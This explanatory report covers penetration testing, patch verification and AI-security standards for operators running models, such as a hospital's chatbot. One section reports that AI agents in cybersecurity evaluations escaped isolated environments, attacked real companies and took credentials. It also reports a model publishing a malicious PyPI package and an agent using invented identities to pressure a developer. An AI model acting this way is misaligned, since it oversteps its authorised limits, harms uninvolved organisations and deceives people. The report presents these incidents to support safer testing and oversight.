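*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose rules an operator could copy. Ten professional testers and several AI agents attacked the live computer science network of a large university. The rules allowed attacks on 12 listed sections of the network, with about 8,000 machines, and put everything else off limits, including outside suppliers and cloud providers. They also banned interrupting services, destroying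 data, locking people out of accounts and sending staff deceptive emails. A researcher watched each AI agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting that machine's network connection. The university's IT staff also monitored the network during the test.

Tests of systems that run models need a few extra limits. A Rowhammer test can crash a GPU for everyone using it, and a failed firmware test can leave a server unable to start, so both belong on spare hardware. To let testers prove they have access without reading a real patient's letter, the hospital can plant an invented letter and a dummy weights file, and count the test as a break-in if the testers retrieve either one.

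### Four starting points

If all the testers start on the internet and none get past the gateway, nobody tests the boundaries behind it. The hospital and its provider can avoid this by starting some testers behind the gateway.

| Where the tester starts | Barrier that should stop the attack | Record that shows it did |
|---|---|---|
| On the internet, with no account | Gateway login and firewall | Refused logins and blocked connections, with times |
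| In a container, as a paying user | The container's limits, then the hypervisor | Denied requests in the host's log, and no access to the planted letter |
| Outside, as the supplier of a model file | Restricted loader and disconnected test machine | The loader's rejection or a blocked outgoing connection |
| On the management network | Controller logins and the rules that keep controllers apart | Failed logins and blocked connections between controllers |

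The tester playing an outsider should try the monitoring ports as well as the chatbot. The tester playing a paying user gets an ordinary account and a GPU, and tries to read the letter planted in another customer's container. The hospital's chatbot users don't get containers, so the closest equivalent there is a tester who starts with control of the inference server.

The model file should be harmless. Its code might do no more than try to create an empty file and contact a server the hospital owns, which is enough to show whether the code ran.

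Testers on the management network need tools other than a web browser, because a real attacker could use such tools to reach a device that browsers refuse to open. At the university, six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a Dell management controller. None found the same flaw in an older controller, because their browsers refused to open its outdated login page. An AI agent called ARTEMIS got into the older controller on both of its runs by using a command-line program that skipped the browser's security check.

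An empty log isn't evidence that a barrier worked, because the attack may never have reached it. Testers should record the time of each attempt so that the operator can match it to a refusal in the log. They should also try the attack on an isolated copy with the barrier switched off, because if it fails there too, the original failure isn't evidence that the barrier works.

### Checking that a patch works

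Suppose the hospital has installed vLLM 0.14.1 to fix the video flaw of February 2026. The quickest check is to read the version number from the container image or installation record. This takes seconds and can cover every machine, but it can miss vulnerable software. Langflow 1.8.2 would have passed because two large databases wrongly listed it as fixed. The check can also raise false alarms, since some suppliers add a fix to an older version without changing the main version number.

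The hospital can also check that the patch is active, because an installed patch does nothing until the server restarts or the new driver loads. It should check which version each running copy of vLLM reports, which driver the kernel has loaded, and which OpenCV library the server is using.

Neither check tests the fix itself, which requires sending a video that triggers the flaw. Testers should send it to an isolated copy of the server, because a successful attack could crash a live one. The copy needs the same image, settings and type of GPU, but no patients' letters or working passwords. Testers should attack a copy running 0.14.0 first, because if the attack fails against that vulnerable version, its failure against 0.14.1 doesn't show that the fix works.

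### Retesting after a patch

A fix can miss a second path to the same flaw, as several of vLLM's fixes did, so a good retest goes beyond the original attack. It sends the same kind of input through every interface the server offers, including live speech and both of its request formats, and checks that ordinary requests still work.

Operators can save these attacks and run them automatically on every new version. A saved test for the February address leak, run against every interface, could have revealed the leak's return before the July advisory did.

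### What 60 patched machines prove

A provider with 10,000 machines can read every version number automatically, but it can't inspect each machine by hand. It can run slow checks on a random sample of machines.

If a share p of a large fleet is unpatched, the chance that n randomly chosen machines are all patched is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% of the fleet unpatched, the chance that 60 machines all pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The 95% confidence limit is the share at which a clean sample would have exactly a 5% chance:

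1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If the provider checks a sample of 60 machines and finds them all patched, it can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 4.9% of its machines are unpatched. If the true share were higher, a sample of that size would contain no unpatched machines less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

| Machines checked, all patched | Share that could still be unpatched | Machines in a fleet of 10,000 |
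|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |

An attacker may need only one of those 490 machines, so a sample of 60 can check the patching process but can't show that the fleet is safe. If one of the 60 is unpatched, the limit rises to about 7.7%. Finding out why the process missed that machine is then more useful than recalculating the percentage.

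All of this assumes that every machine had the same chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 machines are missing from the patching tool's list, perhaps because researchers set them up themselves, and none of them has the patch. A tester who samples from that list could find no unpatched machines every time, whether they pick 60 machines or 600, even though a tenth of the fleet is unpatched. A random sample of 60 from the whole fleet would miss the problem only about 0.2% of the time (0.9⁶⁰).

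The provider should build its list of machines from several sources, such as network scans, purchase records and the management controllers, and use a random number generator to choose which ones to test. If a chosen machine doesn't respond, the tester shouldn't replace it with one that does, because machines that are hard to reach may be the ones that missed the update.

### How strong an attacker to imitate

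The operator also has to decide how skilled and well funded an attacker the testers should imitate. The US research organisation RAND (2024) published a scale for this in a study on preventing the theft of model weights. The study, based partly on interviews with security and AI experts, defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of testing at that level |
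|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Continuous penetration tests, and an elite outside team that can see the design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, by people who know how intelligence agencies work |
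| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for flaws that nobody has disclosed |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 operator also does everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND presented them as guidance and not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

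A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model has no secret weights to protect, but its patients' letters could attract criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Its testers could sensibly imitate an SL3 attacker, leaving out the measures that concern only weights. At SL3, RAND advises assuming that attackers already have some unauthorized access, which is a good reason for testers to start inside the network. Testers at a laboratory with a valuable unreleased model should probably imitate at least an SL4 attacker.

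RAND's patching deadlines need more caution. SL2 allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems, but CISA's 2026 timetable allows only three for the most urgent flaws. An operator could meet the SL2 deadline and still leave a server open to attackers who exploit a flaw within hours.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale from model weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, with five matching levels and 44 ways an attacker could obtain that knowledge. Someone can give away an insight in a short conversation, so testing only the servers would miss much of the risk. Work has also begun on a detailed standard for SL5, starting with buildings and hardware that take years to prepare.

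In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national US effort to reach the top level and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, an operator should regularly review which level it has chosen, because an ordinary criminal may soon be able to do what only a well-funded group could before.

### AI systems as penetration testers

The university test compared AI agents with people. The ten professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers tested six existing combinations of agent and model, along with ARTEMIS, which they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor hands tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings. Up to eight of these agents worked at once. The researchers ran ARTEMIS twice with different models and counted the first ten hours of each run.

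They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and severity, with 8 points for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor observation.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
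| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals, but it cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour and beat five of the professionals. Its full 16-hour run cost $291, so an operator could repeat it every week for about $15,000 a year, while few could afford a human test that often.

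Someone would still have to check ARTEMIS's findings. It once reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical interfaces, and missed one way to control Windows machines, though eight of the ten people found it. Lin and colleagues then chose four of the flaws it had missed and gave it hints, and it found all four. They conclude that it was worse at recognising a weakness than at exploiting one.

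The ranking is less certain than it looks from the scores. It covers only ten people and two ARTEMIS runs, and the scoring favoured difficult attacks over the easy ones that a normal test would report first. The models are also more than a year old.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to AI. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on tests that the security companies NetSPI and Synack ran between May and August 2026. They tried 22 AI configurations on five web applications and compared the results with 425 assessments by 88 human testers. On average, the humans found 23 percentage points more of the known flaws than open-source agent setups did. But the best model with the best supporting software found 44%, close to the 49% baseline for entry-level testers.

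People and AI did best together. On one application, each found 23 of 26 known types of flaw, and together they found all 26. NetSPI and Synack sell testing by human experts, so they have a commercial interest in this result, but it fits the university test, where people and ARTEMIS missed different flaws.

In another trial, an AI agent reported 87 findings in software with 32 known flaws. At least 55 findings therefore needed a person to check them, although some could have been real flaws not among the 32 already known.

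Newer models are much better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the hardest group. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

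Simulated networks can be easier to attack than real ones. AISI has noted that its networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Longer attacks also remain difficult for AI testers. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* that a review of 111 studies found the testers lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages.

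For now, the hospital would benefit from running AI tests often and having people investigate the results. It should still hire human testers for starting points from which an attack needs several steps.

### When AI testers attacked real companies

An AI tester can also go beyond the limits of a test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

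In each case, a Claude model had to find a piece of hidden information on a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environment, knew it was open.

One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four runs, took passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site for Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded the target was real and stopped. The attacks used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

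Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it reported a fourth case and revised that view. It now thinks the models also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated test with no solution within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

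The same month, however, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

AISI also had an incident, after leaving internet access on to make a test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press an open-source developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused.

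Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Most of these rules would suit any operator that uses AI testers.

- **Isolation:** Block internet access by default and verify the block before every test.
- **Scope:** List the permitted targets and actions. Write "You should not access the internet", which is an instruction, instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
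- **A possible task:** Confirm that the test has a solution within its limits, because agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- **Monitoring:** Watch the agent's actions live, and end the run if it breaks the limits.

Before an AI agent attacks the hospital's isolated copy of vLLM, someone should try to reach an outside address from that copy and confirm that the attempt fails. Written limits are also necessary, but an agent can ignore them, so checking the isolation matters most.

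### Measuring how long defenders take to notice

A penetration test can also measure how quickly the operator's staff notice an intruder. The university test couldn't do this because the IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. To get a realistic figure, the hospital should tell only a few managers about the test, including one who can step in before staff mistake it for a real attack and shut down the chatbot.

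The operator should record when the attack starts, when someone recognises it and when staff contain it. In AISI's incident, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and an alarm flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of the 28th. Staff began investigating within minutes and had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Detection therefore took about three days and containment about an hour, so AISI had much more to gain from earlier alarms than from a faster response. Three days can also be long enough to copy a large model's weights slowly.

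Some intrusions are never noticed, and leaving them out makes the results look better than they are. Suppose a hospital runs five test attacks. Staff notice three of them, after 10 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours, and never notice the other two. The average for the three is about 77 minutes, but the median for all five is 3 hours, and 40% of the attacks went unnoticed. That share may be higher in practice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached about break-ins by its models had detected them.

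After improving its alarms, the hospital should repeat the attacks at different times, including at night and on weekends, when fewer people are working.

### What a clean result doesn't prove

If testers find nothing, the system may be secure, or they may have missed something. The ten professionals at the university found 49 different flaws between them, but the best found only 13 and the average was about seven. Most flaws turned up in only one or two people's reports.

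An average tester therefore found about one in seven of the flaws. If every flaw were equally hard to find and the testers worked independently, the chance that all ten would miss a particular one would be

(6/7)¹⁰ = 0.21

So even ten testers would have about a 21% chance of missing the flaw. The true figure could be higher, because the 49 flaws don't include any that nobody found. The testers also had ten hours each, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

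A clean result applies only to the versions, settings and starting points that the testers tried. A flaw disclosed the next day can make it out of date. A test that stops at the container doesn't show whether the provider's hypervisor is secure, and one that imitates an SL2 attacker gives little evidence of whether the protections would stop a criminal syndicate.

Even if testers fail to get through the gateway, an intruder may already be inside. Someone with a stolen password can remain on a fully patched server. To find an intruder, the hospital has to search its logs, accounts and running programs for anything it can't explain.

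## What standards and laws require of operators

A regulator, an insurer or a partner hospital will want to know which standard a hospital meets, even if the hospital is satisfied with its own tests. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They vary a lot in how well they cover the software and hardware beneath a model, and hardly any set a patching deadline in days.

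### China's standard for machine learning algorithms

China's national standard *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (State Administration for Market Regulation and China National Standardization Administration, 2023) took effect on 1 March 2024. The "T" in its number, GB/T 42888-2023, means that it is recommended, not compulsory. It applies to "algorithm providers", which include organisations that run services using an algorithm as well as those that develop one. A hospital that runs a chatbot could therefore count as a provider even if it downloaded the model.

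The standard pairs each set of requirements with methods for assessing them. For algorithm technology, section 5.1 contains the security requirements and section 5.2 the assessment methods. Chapter 6 follows the same structure for services, and chapter 7 covers the assessment process, from preparation to the final report. Operators can use the assessment methods to work out what evidence to keep.

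About half of GB/T 42888 consists of two annexes on services that recommend, rank or generate content. The standard has no normative references, meaning it doesn't make any other standard part of its requirements. An operator that meets it therefore has to check China's general cybersecurity standards separately, which include a duty to patch.

### The duty to patch in China's grading scheme

China's Cybersecurity Law requires organisations that run networks to follow a five-level grading scheme called classified protection. Assessors check systems at levels 1 to 4 against GB/T 28448-2019, *网络安全等级保护测评要求* (国家市场监督管理总局、中国国家标准化管理委员会, 2019). Level 5, for the most important systems, has special arrangements.

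At level 1, the operator must look for security flaws and either fix them promptly or assess the possible effects and then fix them. The assessor reads the records, such as scan results and penetration test reports.

Level 2 keeps this duty and adds a check of the machines themselves. The operator should be able to find known flaws and patch them promptly after thorough testing. The assessor looks for high-risk flaws, for example with a scan or a penetration test, and checks that the operator tested and then installed the patches. A system fully complies only if it passes both checks.

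The weak point is the phrase "promptly after thorough testing". It puts no number on "promptly" or "thorough", so an operator that wants to delay can always say it is still testing.

The list of things to examine is also a little dated. It includes the operating systems of hosts and virtual machines, network devices, databases, middleware and management software. An inference server fits under middleware, but the list doesn't mention GPU drivers or firmware. It ends with "and so on", so an assessor and an operator could disagree about whether it covers a management controller.

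Another level 2 item requires a record of every software component with its version and patches, which is most of what a component inventory would contain. The assessor only has to ask the system administrator whether the record exists. The administrator could truthfully say yes even if the record omits every inference server the researchers set up themselves.

At this level, cloud providers must also separate their customers' virtual networks and completely clear a virtual machine's memory and storage before reusing them. The standard predates LeftoverLocals and doesn't mention GPU memory, but a careful assessor would check that it is cleared too.

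### The Sichuan standard, clause by clause

The most detailed Chinese text on running environments for AI is 四川省网络空间安全协会's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), or T/CSAS 0030-2025, a standard from the provincial Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association. It was published on 28 November 2025 and took effect a month later. Like other association standards, it is voluntary. A drafting note from 四川省网络空间安全协会 (2025) lists GB/T 42888 among the national standards that the drafters followed.

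Chapter 6 covers discriminative algorithms, which sort or label their inputs, such as a program that marks X-rays as normal or abnormal. The clauses on deployment and operation are short, and each has a matching assessment method.

| Clause | What it requires | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.5(a) | A secure running environment, including hardware and network protection | Look for flaws in hardware, software and network settings, test the firewall, permissions and isolation, and run a penetration test (6.2.5) |
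| 6.1.5(b) | Encrypted storage of model parameters | Check the encryption and try to break it (6.2.5) |
| 6.1.6(a) | Continuous monitoring for abnormal behaviour and security events | Run test cases and see whether the monitoring reacts (6.2.6) |
| 6.1.6(b) | Prompt patching of algorithm flaws, with a record of operational risks | Simulate the attack without the patch, confirm that the patch removes the risk, and record the result (6.2.6) |
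| 6.1.6(c) | Control of access rights | Try to get in with different levels of permission (6.2.6) |

Clause 6.1.5(a) is broad enough to cover every layer from the web interface to the chip. But it doesn't list the layers, so an assessor who tests the firewall but not the management controllers could still approve the system. It also doesn't specify how strong an attacker the penetration test should imitate, or how often to repeat the test.

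The patching clause requires patches for flaws in the *algorithm*, but its assessment method covers flaws in the *system and algorithm*. A flaw in the GPU driver is a system flaw, so an operator could argue that the standard doesn't require a patch for it, and an assessor could reply that the assessment method includes checking for one. The assessor's reading makes more sense, because most of the flaws that operators can patch are in ordinary software. The next edition should use the wider wording in both places.

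The assessment method, which simulates the attack with and without the patch, is very good. The hospital needed the same comparison for vLLM's video flaw, and it would have exposed a mislabelled release like Langflow 1.8.2. It provides stronger evidence than the scan and records that satisfy GB/T 28448. The standard should also specify that the test be run on an isolated copy.

### Chatbots fall outside the patching clause

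Chapter 7 of the Sichuan standard covers generative algorithms, which produce new text, images or other data. The chapter's clauses for the same stages deal with a different subject.

| Stage | Discriminative algorithms | Generative algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Secure the running environment and encrypt the parameters | Filter generated content and manage how people use the model |
| Operation | Monitor, patch and control access | Prevent updates from causing harmful content, collect feedback and trace abnormal output |
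| Updates | Verify the update, allow a rollback and keep records | Test the new version's output and plan for problems |

Suppose the hospital runs its X-ray classifier and its chatbot on one server with the same GPU driver. The standard requires a secure running environment and a penetration test for the classifier. If the hospital moves the classifier to another server, those requirements apply there and no longer to the original server, even though the chatbot still depends on the same driver and handles patients' letters.

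The gap is narrower than it appears in the table. Clause 7.1.1(i) requires operators of generative systems to keep a ledger of third-party model components and the status of their vulnerability fixes, and assessors check this ledger. Clause 7.1.1(j) requires a library of attack tests and regular exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. An operator could apply both clauses to infrastructure. But it isn't clear that a "model component" includes an inference server, let alone a driver, and a ledger can list an unfixed flaw without anyone being required to fix it.

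China has a separate national standard for generative AI services, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. CSET notes that the final version adds detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. It also doubts how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given the intense competition among its AI companies.

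The drafters in Sichuan probably concentrated on harmful content because it is the risk that most distinguishes generative models. That would explain the difference between the two chapters but doesn't justify it. The simplest fix is to move the clauses on the running environment and patching into a section that applies to every algorithm.

### A top grade with no infrastructure test

The Sichuan standard sorts algorithms into four grades: basic, standard, enhanced and strict. The grade depends on measures of the model's behaviour, such as how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses prohibited requests, and how closely an attacker can copy it by studying its answers.

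In an annex's worked example, a text-generating model refused 96% of prohibited requests, for a score of 96. A copy trained on its answers matched it 5% of the time, which gave the model a score of 95. Five experts had weighted the two measures equally.

0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 95 = 95.5

Any total of 75 or more earns the strict grade, which the standard describes as suitable for uses such as national security. The calculation leaves out the server, the network and the patches. A model on a server running vLLM 0.14.0, with video enabled and no password, would get the same 95.5.

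The averaging can hide a low score even on the measures it includes. With the same theft score, a model that refused only 55% of prohibited requests would score exactly 75 overall and still earn the strict grade, although 55% alone would earn only the second-lowest grade.

The annex is an illustration, and the standard allows assessors to add measures. The final report must also list any vulnerabilities found, with recommended fixes, so a customer could learn about an unpatched server from the full report but not from the grade alone.

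A minimum requirement would solve this better than adding a patching score to the average. For instance, no system with an unpatched flaw that attackers can reach and are known to be exploiting could get more than the basic grade, however well its model behaved. If patching were instead a third measure with equal weight, the server in the example could score zero on it and still total (96 + 95 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 64, which is the second-highest grade.

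### Europe's baseline standard

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted. This made it the common European text, but it didn't oblige any operator to comply.

The standard separates developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who run one. A company that does both has both sets of duties. The hospital's shared research machine might not be covered at all, because the standard isn't meant for academics who build and test systems that nobody will deploy.

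Principle 6, on infrastructure, has six provisions. Five use "shall", which makes them requirements, and one uses "should", which makes it a recommendation.

- Operators and developers must review who can access their APIs, models, data and training systems, and choose measures to protect them.
- Developers who offer an API must limit attacks through it, for example by capping how fast anyone can send requests.
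- Developers must keep development and model tuning in separate environments, with only the access each task needs.
- Operators and developers must publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability.
- Operators and developers must write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them.
- Operators and developers should make sure that contracts with cloud providers support all of this.

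These provisions are sensible, and the reporting policy takes little effort to set up. But the principle has no provision on GPU drivers, firmware or the separation of customers who share a machine. A provider could meet all six provisions and still run unrelated customers' programs in ordinary containers that share one GPU driver.

Principle 11 requires developers to provide security patches "where possible" and to notify operators, who must deliver the patches to end-users. For a chatbot that people open in a browser, "delivering" a patch can only mean installing it on the server. The principle sets no time limit, and it is unclear who the "developer" is when the flaw is in a network card's firmware, because the card's maker didn't create or adapt an AI system.

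The standard sensibly recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. A small security release such as vLLM 0.14.1 wouldn't need the full process, unlike one with hundreds of changes. This gives operators a reason to install urgent fixes without waiting for the long tests that big upgrades need.

Other provisions fill some of the gaps by requiring operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, test a system before deployment, and log what users and the system do. ETSI recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

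### NIST and ISO/IEC

The US standards agency NIST instead lets organisations set their own deadlines. In its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, the control on fixing flaws (SI-2) requires an organisation to test updates for side effects and to install security updates within a period it chooses after their release. Other controls let the organisation decide how often to run penetration tests and how quickly to deal with the results of a scan.

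In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays to adapt this catalogue to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adds guidance on applying them. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Because the overlays build on an existing catalogue, an operator with a working patching process can extend it to inference servers and drivers instead of creating a separate one for AI.

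The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, dated December 2025, groups its advice into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It describes results an organisation should aim for and helps managers set priorities, but does not set patching deadlines. US federal agencies must use the 800-53 controls, which leave the patching deadline for each organisation to choose, and CISA's directive in effect sets that deadline for them. For private operators, all of this is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

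Customers most often ask suppliers to be certified to ISO/IEC 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security. One of its controls requires an organisation to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities, work out its exposure and take "appropriate measures". ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets out a similar management system for AI, covering areas such as responsibilities and risk assessment. A certificate for either shows that an auditor found a working process, but not that a particular driver has its patch. The organisation can also choose which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a hospital should check that it includes the provider's GPU servers before relying on it.

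### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities", which is broad enough to include an intrusion through an inference server or a driver. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and deceptive inputs.

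High-risk systems include those that decide which emergency patients to treat first. A chatbot that only summarises letters for a clerk probably isn't high-risk, so a hospital could run both on the same server and Article 15 would cover only the triage system.

The system's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must meet Article 15. The hospital is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the instructions require the hospital to install security updates within seven days, the hospital has a legal reason to meet that deadline, even though Article 15 sets no deadline itself. ETSI notes that an operator that changes a system can become a provider.

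Under the original Act, these rules were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and, from 2 August 2027, to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. It is one of the few legal texts on AI that mention infrastructure directly, but "adequately" is as hard to measure as "promptly".

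### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more precise, but it regulates manufacturers of hardware and software rather than the organisations that use their products. From 11 December 2027, products sold in the EU must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market. Manufacturers must also list the components in their software, fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates, free of charge in most cases. They generally have to do this for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. Where technically possible, they must supply security fixes separately from new features. This is useful to operators because a release can combine one fix with hundreds of other changes, as has happened with vLLM.

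The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must report it to a national response team and to ENISA.

| Report | Deadline | If the manufacturer learns of the attack on Monday 1 March at 9:00 and releases a fix on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of it | Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 |
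| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | 24 March |

These reports go to authorities, so the hospital won't learn directly from them that its server is at risk. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the law doesn't specify within how many hours. The hospital still needs to follow the developers' advisories.

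Under the Act, a volunteer open-source project that doesn't sell its program isn't a manufacturer, and a foundation that supports one has lighter duties than a manufacturer. But a company that sells a product containing open-source code is responsible for the whole product. A hospital that buys a packaged inference server can therefore expect the manufacturer to owe it patches. If it downloads the same code for free, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and it will have to do more of the security work itself.

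The Act could help most with firmware. Some server makers took weeks to pass on AMI's fix for its management controller, and the Act will make each of them responsible for the components inside its servers. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether 37 days counts as "without delay" under the Act.

An EU hospital's own duties come mainly from another law, the NIS2 directive, which member states turn into national rules. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including health care, to manage cybersecurity risks and handle vulnerabilities. It sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as the Cyber Resilience Act for the first reports of a serious incident, but no deadline for installing a patch.

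### How the texts compare

| Text | Who must act | Deadline for patching | Proof required | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 28448-2019, level 2 | Operators in China's grading scheme | "Promptly", after thorough testing | Scan or penetration test, plus records | The standard is recommended, but the scheme is a legal duty |
| T/CSAS 0030-2025 | Anyone who adopts it | "Promptly" for discriminative algorithms, none for generative ones | Simulated attack with and without the patch | Voluntary |
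| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and system operators | None | Tests before deployment, and logs | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by choice | A period the organisation fills in | Records and tests of each control | For federal agencies |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Organisations that want a certificate | None | An audit of the process | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | None | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
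| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | "Without delay" | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

The European laws in this table set precise deadlines for reporting flaws but vague ones for repairing them. Lawmakers can fairly require any company to report a flaw within 24 hours, whereas a repair may take an afternoon or several months. But patients' letters stay exposed until someone repairs the flaw, however quickly the manufacturer reports it.

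The Sichuan standard has the strongest test of whether a patch works, but it is voluntary and its patching clause doesn't cover chatbots. An operator can combine standards, for example by using the Sichuan test to check patches and setting the patching deadline that NIST leaves operators to choose.

### "Promptly" or fourteen days

There are good reasons for a standard to say "promptly" instead of setting a fixed deadline. The right speed depends on the system, and the committee writing the standard can't know whether a driver update will interrupt one chatbot or a training run on 512 machines. A fixed deadline can also push an operator into installing an update that breaks the service. Sometimes no working patch exists, so an operator that installed Langflow 1.8.2 within a day would have met almost any deadline and still been vulnerable.

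Numbers in a standard also go out of date. GB/T 28448 went seven years between editions, from 2012 to 2019. CSET's *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021) translates what appears to be an early draft of GB/T 42888, dated two years before the final version. A 30-day deadline that looked strict when a committee started work might look lax by the time it finished. CISA dropped its own three-week rule in 2026.

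A requirement to patch promptly is hard to enforce because "prompt" is vague. If one operator patches an exposed server in 3 days and another takes 43, both can call that prompt, and an assessor who disagrees can't cite a deadline in the text. People tend to decide whether a patch was prompt only after a break-in, when the answer can help assign blame but is too late to prevent the harm.

A numerical deadline also helps the engineers who do the patching. An engineer who wants to stop a busy GPU cluster has to argue with someone who can say exactly how much income the company will lose. That person can't put off a patch due by Thursday as easily as one that is only required "promptly".

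Fixed deadlines can also slow patching, because people aim for the deadline. If the rule is 14 days, many patches that could go in on day 2 will go in on day 13. Staff may also be tempted to record a server as unreachable to get more time. An assessor can find both problems in the records, whereas a rule that only requires patching "promptly" allows the same delays and makes them harder to detect.

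On balance, fixed deadlines are better for flaws that outsiders can reach, because attacks on them can begin within hours. For other flaws, leaving the deadline blank, as NIST does, is a reasonable compromise. The operator fills in a number that suits its systems, and the assessor holds the operator to it. Someone still has to set an upper limit, because an operator could otherwise write "365 days". A regulator or customer can do that in a separate document, which is much quicker to revise than a standard.

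### Rewriting one clause so that an assessor can test it

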